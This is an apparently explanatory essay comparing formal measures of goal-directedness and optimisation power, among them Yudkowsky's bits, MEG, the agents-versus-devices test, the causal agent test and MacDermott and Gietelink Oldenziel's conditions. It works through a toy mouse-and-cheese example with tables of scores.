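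The formula needs a ranking that we have independent reason to believe. Otherwise, if a coin landed in some random-looking pattern over 30 tosses, we could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that pattern, and the formula would assign the result 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore adds that a supposed goal must make our predictions shorter overall, even after we count the length of the goal's description. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" already describes it completely and a desire for heads adds nothing.

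Optimisation power also makes no allowance for ability. A weak chess player who tries as hard as possible may get worse results than a strong one who is hardly trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the resources and capabilities one has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within capability − random result).

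Each result here is an average utility. Our mouse's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and that of a mouse that steps at random is 0. If our mouse can reach the cheese every time, the best result is 1 and its score is 0.6. A score above 1 would mean we had underestimated its capability.

The best result within a model's capability is hard to determine. Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks with toy blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument. They first tested each model on measuring alone and recorded its errors. Then they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the building task and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of the simulated result. They often took too few measurements when measuring was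 only one step of a larger task.

This method assumes that a model does its best when its only task is to measure. If it is careless there too, the method will underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

Three other definitions build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We don't need this stance for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

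Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the stance into a probability. They compare two explanations of a sequence of actions. Under one, the system is a device, which follows some rule from inputs to outputs. Under the other it is an agent, which usually picks the best action for some goal but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

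P(agent) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over the devices.

They tried this on a marker that moves around a grid containing walls and coloured balloons. When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation gave its moves a probability nearly 300 million times as high as the agent explanation did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation gave the higher probability, by a factor of about 900. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn right when facing a wall" predicted its path better than assuming that any of the four balloons was its goal, although the marker might seem to be pursuing something.

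We can apply a simplified version of Orseau and colleagues' method to our mouse, which they don't discuss. Suppose we watch 20 trials, ten with the cheese on each side, and the mouse steps towards the cheese in eight of the ten trials on each side. Described as an agent that wants cheese, the mouse has one unknown error rate. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a particular sequence with 16 successes in 20 trials has probability 1/(21 × 4,845), or 1 in 101,745. (There are 4,845 such sequences, and the 21 is for the possible numbers of successes, from 0 to 20.) Described as a device, the mouse has one unknown rate for cheese on the left and another for cheese on the right. The same reasoning gives 1/(11 × 45) for each side, and 1 in 245,025 for both together. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 0.71.

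That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mouse that steps towards the cheese exactly half the time on each side still gets a 0.66 probability of being an agent. It scores this high because the agent explanation has one unknown rate and the device explanation has two. A mouse that always steps left gets a probability of only about 3 in 100,000. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that in such simple settings a goal can't shorten the description of a behaviour much, since the description is already very short.

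MacDermott and colleagues measure the predictive value of a goal in a different way, by comparing it with pure chance. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, we need the policy, a utility function and a model of how actions lead to outcomes. There are three steps:

1. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it with the highest Shannon entropy. This is Jaynes's method, with a fixed average utility instead of a fixed average energy.
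2. From these model policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system does.
3. Work out the average of ln(m) − ln(1/n), where m is the probability the model gave to the action taken and n is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, add up the averages.

For a single decision, the model policies give each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. For the mouse, U is +1 or −1, and β = ln 2 makes e^(βU) equal to 2 or 1/2. The action with U = +1 then has probability 2/2.5 = 0.8, so this model matches the mouse exactly. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess gets ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the MEG. In this example, it also equals ln 2 minus the Shannon entropy of the mouse's choice between stepping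 towards the cheese and away from it.

If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest MEG over a set of candidates, but the result depends heavily on the set. If the candidates include utility functions of the actions themselves, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards exactly what the policy did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little.

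MEG also depends on how demanding the goal is. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area in the corner of a grid without falling off a cliff. An optimal policy had a MEG of 37.8 when the goal area was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares. A larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy is likely to have come about. One way to generate policies is to pick them at random. Another is to pick a random reward function, which gives each situation or move a number, and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their measure is a ratio:

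G = P(policy | random reward, then near-optimal policy) / P(policy | random policy).

They also use a version where only a few situations carry reward, so a good policy has to plan many steps ahead.

The mouse can follow one of four fixed rules: always step towards the cheese, always step away from it, always step left or always step right. Random choice gives each a probability of 1/4. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Half of the random reward functions then give a higher reward for getting it and half for missing it, so the first two rules are each optimal with probability 1/2 and have G = 2. The other two have G = 0. But if the reward can also depend on which side the cheese is on, all four rules are equally likely to be optimal and each has G = 1. (This example isn't in Xu and Rivera's paper.) G therefore depends on the set of possible rewards, just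 as MEG depends on the candidate utility functions.

The probabilities in the ratio are hard to calculate for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common, the ratio equals the odds, so if the classifier gives the second method a probability of 80%, G = 4. In small random environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy ever stayed put.

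They then adapted the idea to a language model, Llama 2, training some copies on a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, to imitate rare rewards, and others on every token. A classifier given the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained. Whether it also detects goal-directedness depends on how well training on one token imitates planning for a distant reward, which the experiment didn't test.

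### Changing the world or looking inside

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does not, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Yet the rock's behaviour looks optimal if we imagine that it wants to stop the water, so they argue that we can't recognise agents only from what they do.

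The input is therefore a set of experiments. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse on ice, which moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If we lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should switch to left.

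A switch shows that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese is, but we also have to show that the cheese is the reason. Two further experiments do this:

- We disconnect the mouse's choice from its movement, so that it ends up in the same place whatever it chooses. If it was choosing left or right to get cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the cheese's location.
- We disconnect the mouse's position from its chance of getting cheese. It should then stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted to be in a certain place only as a means to the cheese.

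Kenton and colleagues' procedure produces a diagram that marks which variables are decisions and which are goals, but it gives no score. They prove that it finds the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that we can change every part of the environment in a way the agents notice. If these assumptions fail, the procedure may find agents where there are none.

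The causal test can also correct mistakes about real designs. Some researchers proposed making content recommenders safer by training them on predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the predictions are based on past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. By this test, the system may still be trying to influence people.

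MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal test, list several of its weaknesses. The test requires us to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the settings that an experimenter changes, such as the slipperiness of the ice. We can describe the same mouse with or without these labels, but the test finds an agent only when they are present. It also gives a yes or no answer where we might want a degree, and it is hard to apply in practice.

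Another option is to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine that has internal states, receives inputs and gives an output that depends on its state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard kind of problem in which one must earn rewards in a world whose true condition one can't see directly. The machine counts as solving a given POMDP if we can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that two conditions hold:

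1. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
2. The output in each state is the best action for someone who holds that belief.

In this definition, an agent is the machine together with the POMDP. Suppose a mouse's nose is right 80% of the time, and the mouse always follows it. The mouse has two internal states, "smelled left" and "smelled right". We can read "smelled left" as the belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, and stepping left is the best action given that belief, so the mouse meets the definition even though it misses the cheese one time in five.

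The mouse's beliefs don't have to be true. If someone removes all the cheese, the mouse still counts as an agent because its actions are consistent with its beliefs. Calling it an agent is more informative when the goal is demanding, since if every action earned the same reward, every action would be optimal.

Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes most real animals, and applying it requires full knowledge of the machine's inner workings. They present it as an example of what an answer could look like, not as a description of living things. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a paper from the same research programme, instead interprets only behaviour observable from outside.

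### One mouse, four scores

Four of the definitions give a number for a mouse that is sometimes wrong. The table compares our mouse with one that always reaches the cheese, one that steps at random, and one that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8. For the third column, we assume that every mouse could reach the cheese every time if it tried. The last column uses the 20 trials from earlier.

| Mouse | Average optimisation power (bits) | Share of capability used | MEG (nats) | Probability of being an agent |
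|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Reaches it with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Steps at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Avoids it with probability 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The random mouse gets 0.5 bits of optimisation power because the formula also counts lucky results. With many ranked outcomes, a random choice would average about 1.44 bits. If we subtract the random mouse's 0.5 bits from every score, our mouse has 0.3 and the avoider has −0.3, which are half of their scores in the next column. So for these four mice, optimisation power and the share of capability differ only in scale and zero point.

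MEG ranks the mice differently from optimisation power. It gives the avoider the same score as our mouse and the random mouse a lower one, whereas optimisation power puts the random mouse above the avoider. The model policy that fits the avoider has β = −ln 2, meaning that it prefers lower utility, and it predicts the avoider's steps as well as our mouse's model policy predicts our mouse's steps. A mouse that misses the cheese 80% of the time is probably avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance, which would change the avoider's score to −0.19. The probability of being an agent also treats seeking and avoiding cheese symmetrically, because an agent with an error rate of 0.8 behaves like one that avoids cheese.

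Both orders make sense. Someone who wants the cheese eaten should prefer the random mouse to the avoider. But for predicting where a mouse will go, knowing the cheese's location helps a lot with the avoider and not at all with the random mouse.

The measures also differ on how far our mouse falls short of the perfect one. It scores 60% as high as the perfect mouse on the share of capability, but only 28% as high on MEG. The share of capability rises by the same amount with each extra success at getting cheese. MEG measures how well the goal predicts the mouse's steps, and a goal that fails to explain one step in five leaves much of the uncertainty in place. The mouse's choice still has an entropy of 0.72 bits out of a possible 1.

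These numbers also depend on what the mouse can do and what it knows. The mouse with a poor nose also reaches the cheese with probability 0.8, and its optimisation power is still 0.8 bits. But its share of capability used is 1 instead of 0.6, because it can't do any better with that nose. Its MEG is 0.69 if we treat the smell as the information it acts on, because it follows the smell every time. If we wrongly assume that it knows where the cheese is, we get 0.19, which could lead us to conclude that it isn't really trying.

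### Two mice with identical behaviour

Two mice might both know where the cheese is and each step towards it with probability 0.8. One is hard-wired, so the sight of cheese always triggers the same movements, including errors. The other is adaptable and has learned from experience that stepping towards the cheese usually gets it fed. As long as the cage stays the same, the mice behave identically and get the same scores in every column of the table.

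Suppose we put the mice on a moving floor that carries them in the opposite direction to their steps. After some practice, the adaptable mouse learns to step away from the cheese and again reaches it with probability 0.8. The hard-wired mouse keeps stepping towards the cheese and now reaches it with probability 0.2. Under the causal test, the adaptable mouse is therefore an agent and the hard-wired one isn't. The test still relies on behaviour, but it includes behaviour in an altered cage.

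Recalculating MEG on the moving floor alone wouldn't separate the two mice, because the hard-wired mouse would look like one that avoids cheese and would still score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG across altered environments might help, but leave this to future work. We can try it here by using the normal floor in half of the trials and the moving floor in the other half, with a light that shows which is in use. The hard-wired mouse gets the cheese in half of all trials, as a random mouse would, so its best-fitting β and its MEG are both 0. The adaptable mouse knows what the light means, so it still scores 0.19. MEG can therefore also separate the two mice, but only if the trials include the moving floor and a single β has to fit both floors.

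The adaptable mouse needs a chance to notice the change. If we switched on the moving floor without warning for a single trial, it would fail just as the hard-wired mouse does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition that requires a system to adapt only if it is aware of its new influence on the world. Kenton and colleagues instead keep the change in place over many trials and measure behaviour after learning has finished.

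Whether the hard-wired mouse is an agent also depends on what we count as the system. If floors had always moved this way, evolution would probably have produced mice wired to step away from cheese. The mouse together with the evolution that produced it would adapt, so it could count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. If we changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Similarly, an AI system that learned by trial and error and no longer learns is generally not an agent by their definition, while its training process is. They take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

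Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't consider how a system was created or require it to adapt. A mouse hard-wired to follow its poor sense of smell passes their test, because its steps are optimal for the beliefs we can assign to it. It fails the causal test, because it would keep following its nose on the moving floor. We can call the mouse an agent if we want to know whether its actions fit a set of beliefs and goals, but not if we want to know whether it would find a new way to the cheese when the old one stopped working.

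## Can conditions like Shannon's single out a measure of optimisation?

Shannon started from conditions and proved that only one formula meets them, whereas every definition in the previous section starts from a formula or a procedure. Matt MacDermott, the first author of the MEG paper, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried Shannon's approach for optimisation in *Optimisation Measures* (2023). They list six formal conditions and prove that these leave little except expected utility, the probability-weighted average of utility. They present this as evidence against looking for a theory of optimisation modelled on Shannon's.

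In this setting, an optimisation measure takes three inputs. The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if nobody optimises, the achieved distribution gives the probabilities after someone has acted, and the utility function rates the outcomes. The measure combines these into one number for how much the action improved the outcomes.

A case they use against Yudkowsky's measure serves as an example throughout. Three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. By default each has a probability of 1/3, so the expected utility is 7/3, or about 2.33. One action, the sure thing, guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. The other, the gamble, gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2.

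### The conditions

1. **Continuity.** A tiny change in any input changes the score only slightly. They say only that this seems reasonable.
2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. **Invariance under translation.** So does adding a constant to all of them. Both versions of a utility function describe the same preferences, so the score shouldn't depend on which one we wrote down.
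4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An action that leaves expected utility where it was has done no optimising.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score. Together with the fourth condition, this makes the score positive for improvements and negative for deteriorations.
6. **Convex-linearity.** If a coin decides which of two actions to take, the score is the average of the two scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

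The sixth condition holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average over the outcomes it may produce. Shannon's theory works the same way, since an outcome with probability p contributes −log p and entropy is the average of these contributions.

The seventh condition, which is informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utilities, as information did for probability. A weird one would be brittle, for instance by changing when we add an outcome that can't happen.

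### What the six conditions leave

In the example, convex-linearity gives the outcomes scores a, b and c, from worst to best. An action that gets the best outcome three times in four and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of 3, the same as getting the middle outcome for certain, so the two must score the same. If one scored higher, we could make it very slightly worse, and it would still score higher despite having the lower expected utility. So b = ¼a + ¾c. The default must score zero, so a + b + c = 0. The only solutions are a = −7, b = 2 and c = 5, all multiplied by the same positive number.

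These are the original utilities with 7/3 subtracted and the result multiplied by 3. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove the general version as their Proposition 1. A measure meets all six conditions exactly when

score = c × (expected utility achieved − expected utility of the default),

where c is now a positive factor that depends continuously on the default and the utility function, and shrinks when we scale the utilities up. Their proof uses the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that utilities are unique up to scaling and shifting. Two sets of outcome scores that rank all distributions alike can differ only in those two ways.

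For c, they suggest dividing by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. If these are the best and worst outcomes, the sure thing scores (3 − 7/3)/4 = 1/6 and the gamble scores −1/12. They find this measure uninteresting because it is just the expectation of a utility function.

The conditions also contain a small contradiction, which the proof does not address. By the second condition, the score of the sure thing stays the same as we shrink all the utilities towards zero. In the limit all outcomes are equally good, so every action has the same expected utility and the score must be zero. By continuity, the score must also be zero before the limit, which violates strict monotonicity. Excluding the case of total indifference removes the contradiction, and the proposition still holds. We then have to divide by the gap in utility between whichever outcomes are best and worst, because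 the gap between two fixed outcomes can vanish or change sign.

### Evidence, but not an impossibility proof

*Optimisation Measures* calls the proposition "moderately strong evidence" that the first six conditions rule out the seventh. The proposition doesn't prove this, because c remains free and a subtle choice of c might still produce something interesting. No one could rule that out without defining "interesting".

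For a given default and goal, c is the same for every action, so every measure that meets the six conditions ranks the actions by expected utility. The choice of c could therefore matter only for comparisons between different defaults or different goals.

Dividing by the gap between the best and worst utilities makes the score depend on impossible outcomes. If we add a fourth outcome with utility −96 and probability zero, the gap grows from 4 to 100 and the sure thing's score falls from 0.167 to 0.007. If we divide by the standard deviation of the default's utilities instead, the sure thing scores 0.39 standard deviations whatever impossible outcomes we add. However, this formula is undefined when the default outcome is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero.

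The share of capability that Everitt and colleagues measured also has this form if every outcome is within reach. Its c is one divided by the gap between the best outcome and the default, which gives the sure thing a value of 0.4. This is only rescaled expected utility, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel may be right that such a measure contains no new idea. It can still be worth calculating, because it lets us compare results on tasks with different units.

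### Where Yudkowsky's measure fails

Yudkowsky's measure is the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. It meets three of the six conditions. It meets both invariance conditions because it uses only the order of the outcomes, and it is convex-linear because it averages over them.

The measure fails strict monotonicity in the example because it scores the gamble above the sure thing, although the gamble's expected utility is 2 and the sure thing's is 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the sure thing's (counting that outcome itself), so the sure thing scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 0 bits half the time and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the other half, for an average of 0.79 bits.

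No measure based only on order could avoid this. If the middle outcome had a utility of 1 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the gamble would have the higher expected utility. A measure that gives the same result in both cases must violate the fifth condition in at least one of them.

The other two failures are similar:

- **Continuity.** If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 towards 4, the best outcome keeps its 1.58 bits until the two are exactly equal, and then drops to 0.58.
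- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** The default itself scores 0.72 bits on average. Subtracting this from every score sets the zero point correctly, but the sure thing then gets −0.14 and the gamble 0.07, so an improvement counts as negative and a deterioration as positive.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried to repair the measure by using utilities as weights. Their version is based on the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured from the worst outcome. It does worse here, because the sure thing scores zero and the gamble scores 0.40 bits.

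They also reject it as weird because a very bad but impossible outcome can push the score arbitrarily low. But their formula doesn't give this result. An impossible outcome with utility −1,000 makes the weights nearly equal, which brings back Yudkowsky's original scores and raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 bits to 1.58. The measure is still brittle, because an impossible outcome can raise the score.

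In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had already suggested a different way to bring in utilities, by rating a plan on how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. If the only plans were the gamble and the three that guarantee one outcome, half of them would do at least as well as the sure thing, which would score 1 bit. Three in four would do at least as well as the gamble, which would score 0.42 bits. These scores are in the right order, but they depend on the list of plans. Adding ten more plans that guarantee the worst outcome would raise the sure thing's score to 2.8 bits.

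### Garrabrant's proposal

If the six conditions together are too strong, one of them must be dropped. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It is based on disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from its default, whether or not anyone likes the result. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count.

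MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the KL divergence. For an improvement,

score = the smallest D(default‖q), over all distributions q with at least the achieved expected utility.

In the example, q has to reach an expected utility of 3. The closest such distribution gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and its divergence is (1/3)(log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂ ⅔), or 0.14 bits. The sure thing has an infinite divergence because it rules out outcomes that the default allows, so nearly all of its disturbance was unnecessary. An action that guarantees the best outcome gets an infinite score, since no other distribution has as high an expected utility. If the two arguments of the divergence were swapped, that action would score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

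When the achieved distribution has lower expected utility than the default, the score is minus the size of the smallest disturbance that would bring it back up to the default's level. For the gamble, moving a little probability from the worst outcome to the best is enough, so it scores −0.02 bits.

| Measure | Sure thing | Gamble | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain divided by the gap from worst to best | 0.17 | −0.08 | none of the six |
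| Yudkowsky (bits) | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Yudkowsky with utility weights (bits) | 0 | 0.40 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Gain divided by the size of the default's expected utility | 0.29 | −0.14 | 3 |
| Garrabrant (bits) | 0.14 | −0.02 | 6, and 5 for deteriorations |

The fourth row adapts a measure that Alex Altair suggested in 2012. Adding 10 to every utility would lower the sure thing's score from 0.29 to 0.05.

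The last entry differs from MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 2, under which only the sixth condition fails. They prove monotonicity for improvements and describe the case of deteriorations as similar, but there it fails. An action that gives the worst outcome with probability 1/3 and the middle one with probability 2/3 has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.047. One that gives the worst with probability 0.51 and the best with probability 0.49 has a lower expected utility, 1.96, but a higher score, −0.025. This happens because the disturbance for deteriorations starts from the achieved distribution, so the score depends on that distribution's whole shape. A footnote in their post suggests instead using the least disturbance of the default that does as badly, which depends only on expected utility and so restores the fifth condition.

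### What replaces the average?

Without convex-linearity, the score for a random choice between two kinds of training need not equal the average of their scores. For example, if a mouse finds the cheese half the time by default, Garrabrant's measure gives 0.03 bits to training that raises its success rate to 0.6, and 0.74 bits to training that raises it to 0.9. If a fair coin decides which training the mouse gets, its overall success rate is 0.75, and the measure gives 0.21 bits, while the average of the two scores is 0.38 bits.

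MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information, because an action's score is no longer the plain average of the scores for single outcomes. But Rényi also gave up the plain average and still kept a contribution for each outcome.

Garrabrant's measure, with the footnote's version for deteriorations, is an average of this kind, though *Optimisation Measures* doesn't make this comparison. For a fixed default and goal, the score depends only on expected utility and rises with it. We can therefore give each outcome the score it would have if it were certain, convert the scores back into utilities, average those, and convert the result into a score. The same procedure works for any measure that meets the first five conditions.

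For Rényi's entropies, additivity allows only a linear or an exponential function. The first five conditions on a measure of optimisation don't restrict the function in this way. For example, the cube of the expected-utility gain, divided by the cube of the gap between best and worst, meets all five, as do many other formulas. A commenter on the post asked whether dropping convex-linearity would leave too large a space of measures, and it does. Garrabrant's KL divergence is a sensible choice from that space, but no theorem singles it out.

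Rényi's change of average also produced new rankings, but Garrabrant's change does not, because strict monotonicity and continuity already force every such measure to rank actions by expected utility. Replacing the sixth condition therefore changes only the scale of the measure.

### The missing rule for combining acts

None of the six conditions corresponds to Shannon's chain rule, because none covers two acts together. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call such a rule the most interesting direction for future work. They mention two possible rules, one for successive acts and one for independent acts, and we can test both against Proposition 1.

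The scores of successive acts should add, so that the score for going from a first distribution to a third equals the score from the first to a second plus the score from the second to the third. This resembles the functoriality condition that Baez and colleagues set for losses of information. The result of the first step is the default for the second. Gains in expected utility already add, so the scores add only if c is the same for every default. This condition rules out dividing by the default's standard deviation and rules out the share of capability. It allows dividing by the gap between best and worst, even though that was the brittle choice.

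Garrabrant's measure fails this rule. Raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.75 in one step scores 0.21 bits, but raising it to 0.6 and then to 0.75 scores 0.03 and 0.08 bits, a total of about 0.11.

Suppose two mice act independently in separate cages, and the total utility is the sum of the utilities in the two cages. If the gains are g₁ and g₂, the separate scores are c₁g₁ and c₂g₂, and the joint score is c(g₁ + g₂). The separate scores add up to the joint score for all gains only if c, c₁ and c₂ are equal. But if we double the utilities in the first cage, scaling invariance halves c₁ and leaves c₂ unchanged, so they can't stay equal. Therefore, no measure that meets the six conditions is additive over independent acts in this sense.

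Shannon didn't have this problem, because the probabilities of independent events multiply without any further choice. To add the utilities from two cages, we need an exchange rate between those utilities, and the second condition prevents the separate scores from containing one. Garrabrant's measure isn't additive here either. Two mice that each raise their success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 score 0.32 bits each, but about 0.58 bits together.

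Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) gets additivity over time more directly. He scores single states with Yudkowsky's formula and defines the optimisation between two moments as the later score minus the earlier one. Moving from the worst outcome to the middle one gives 0.58 bits, and moving on to the best gives 1 more, for a total of 1.58. The intermediate score cancels, so any score for states would give additivity, and additivity of this kind is no reason to prefer the logarithm. Altair also subtracts the average optimisation over many starting points, for systems that tend to improve by default.

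### Should the conditions use utilities at all?

Altair would reject the fifth condition. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he defines optimisation as a system's state moving up some ordering, and treats agents as a special case. In his example, space probes land on a planet and roll to the bottom of its craters. The lower a probe gets, the more optimised its state, and we don't need numbers for how much better one depth is than another. On this view, the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4 doesn't reveal a defect in Yudkowsky's measure, because the measure was never meant to track expected utility.

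*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that this works poorly when outcomes are uncertain, since an ordering doesn't determine whether a certain outcome is better than a gamble. An ordering can rank some uncertain prospects, when one is at least as likely as the other to reach every level, but many pairs remain unranked, as with majorization. We could average Yudkowsky's bits, but then 0, 0.58 and 1.58 are a new set of utilities. The post concludes that measuring how well agents optimise leads back to maximising a value, which casts doubt on the usefulness of orderings.

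Commenters on *Optimisation Measures* questioned monotonicity for another reason. One imagined someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so by monotonicity it shows more optimisation, although the robbery is harder to carry out. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation, and another was that dropping monotonicity would require an argument about what the measure is for. If we ignore the value of the result, KL divergence from the default, without Garrabrant's minimum, would be one way to score the robbery's difficulty.

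### Where does the default come from?

All these measures take the default as given, and Abram Demski doubts that we can construct one in general. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), he considers Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a passenger to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any single turn, but he can predict the arrival. If the default is random turns, and they would get the car there in time once in 1,024 trips, the friend scores 10 bits.

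But the passenger doesn't believe that the car would go astray. If he is 95% sure of arriving, and we use that as the default, the friend scores only 0.07 bits. To get the higher number, he has to forget that the driver is competent and keep the rest of his beliefs. Demski suspects that a precise procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget. If so, we could use the measure to confirm that something is an agent, but not to find agents. His alternative replaces the default with a test of whether an observer would adopt the other's beliefs or choices as better than their own.

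A commenter replied that people do this kind of forgetting easily, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation. Demski agreed but still doubted that mathematics could capture it. Altair accepts that the default depends on our purpose. The probes' behaviour surprises someone who expects a smooth planet but not someone who knows about the craters.

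Shannon's theory also takes its probabilities as given, but we can check them by counting the letters a source emits. We can check a default this way only if we can remove the optimiser and watch what happens, which is easy when the optimiser is a mouse in a cage and much harder when it is evolution.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also raise the doubt that following the analogy with information theory may put form over substance, and that clear uses should guide the search instead. Yudkowsky's measure fares better by that standard than by the six conditions. If we draw outcomes from the default until one is at least as good as the outcome achieved, the average number of draws is 2 to the power of the score, or three draws for the best outcome in the example. This gives the score a definite meaning, but someone choosing between the sure thing and the gamble would need to know something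 else.

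## Which measures of goal-directedness are already linked by theorems?

Exact conversions and limits connect the Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropies. Measures of goal-directedness have far fewer such connections. Most of the published theorems concern only MEG, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy. One recent chain of inequalities connects several other quantities. The remaining links are either informal comparisons or results we have to derive ourselves.

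### Theorems about MEG

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG doesn't change if we add a constant to all utilities or multiply them by any nonzero number. Because that number can be negative, a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it.

A common shortcut in inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property, because it puts the utilities into the exponential formula with β fixed at 1. Doubling the utilities then raises the average log-probability of a mouse's steps from −0.13 to −0.018 if the mouse always reaches the cheese, but lowers it from −0.53 to −0.82 for our mouse, which reaches the cheese with probability 0.8. With MEG we choose the best β each time, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the model policy unchanged.

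MEG also always lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A random policy scores zero, and a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy reaches the maximum. For ten decisions with two actions each, the maximum is 6.93 nats. MEG is zero if the decisions can't affect the goal. For example, if a machine feeds a mouse no matter what the mouse does, all policies have the same expected utility, and the only model policy is the random one.

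For tasks with several steps, they prove that each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum-entropy policy if the task is a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the current situation and the next one depends only on that situation and the action. We find the policy by working backwards. At the last step, an action's probability is proportional to e^(βU). At earlier steps, U is replaced by Q, the utility gained now plus the expected value of the next situation. A situation's value is (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ), summed over the actions available there. To find the best β, we raise it as long as the real policy gets more utility than the model policy, and stop when they get the same.

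Another theorem applies when some variables S screen off a target T from the decision, meaning that once we know S, also knowing the decision doesn't help us predict T. The MEG towards S is then at least as high as the MEG towards T, where each is the highest score over all utility functions of S or T respectively. The proof assigns each value of S the average utility of T given that value. Every model policy for T is then also a model policy for S, and adding model policies can't make the best prediction worse.

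Suppose a mouse always takes the first of three tunnels, and the first two contain cheese. If its goal is cheese, the best model policy gives the first tunnel a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for choosing at random, so the MEG is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. If its goal is to be in the first tunnel, the MEG is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

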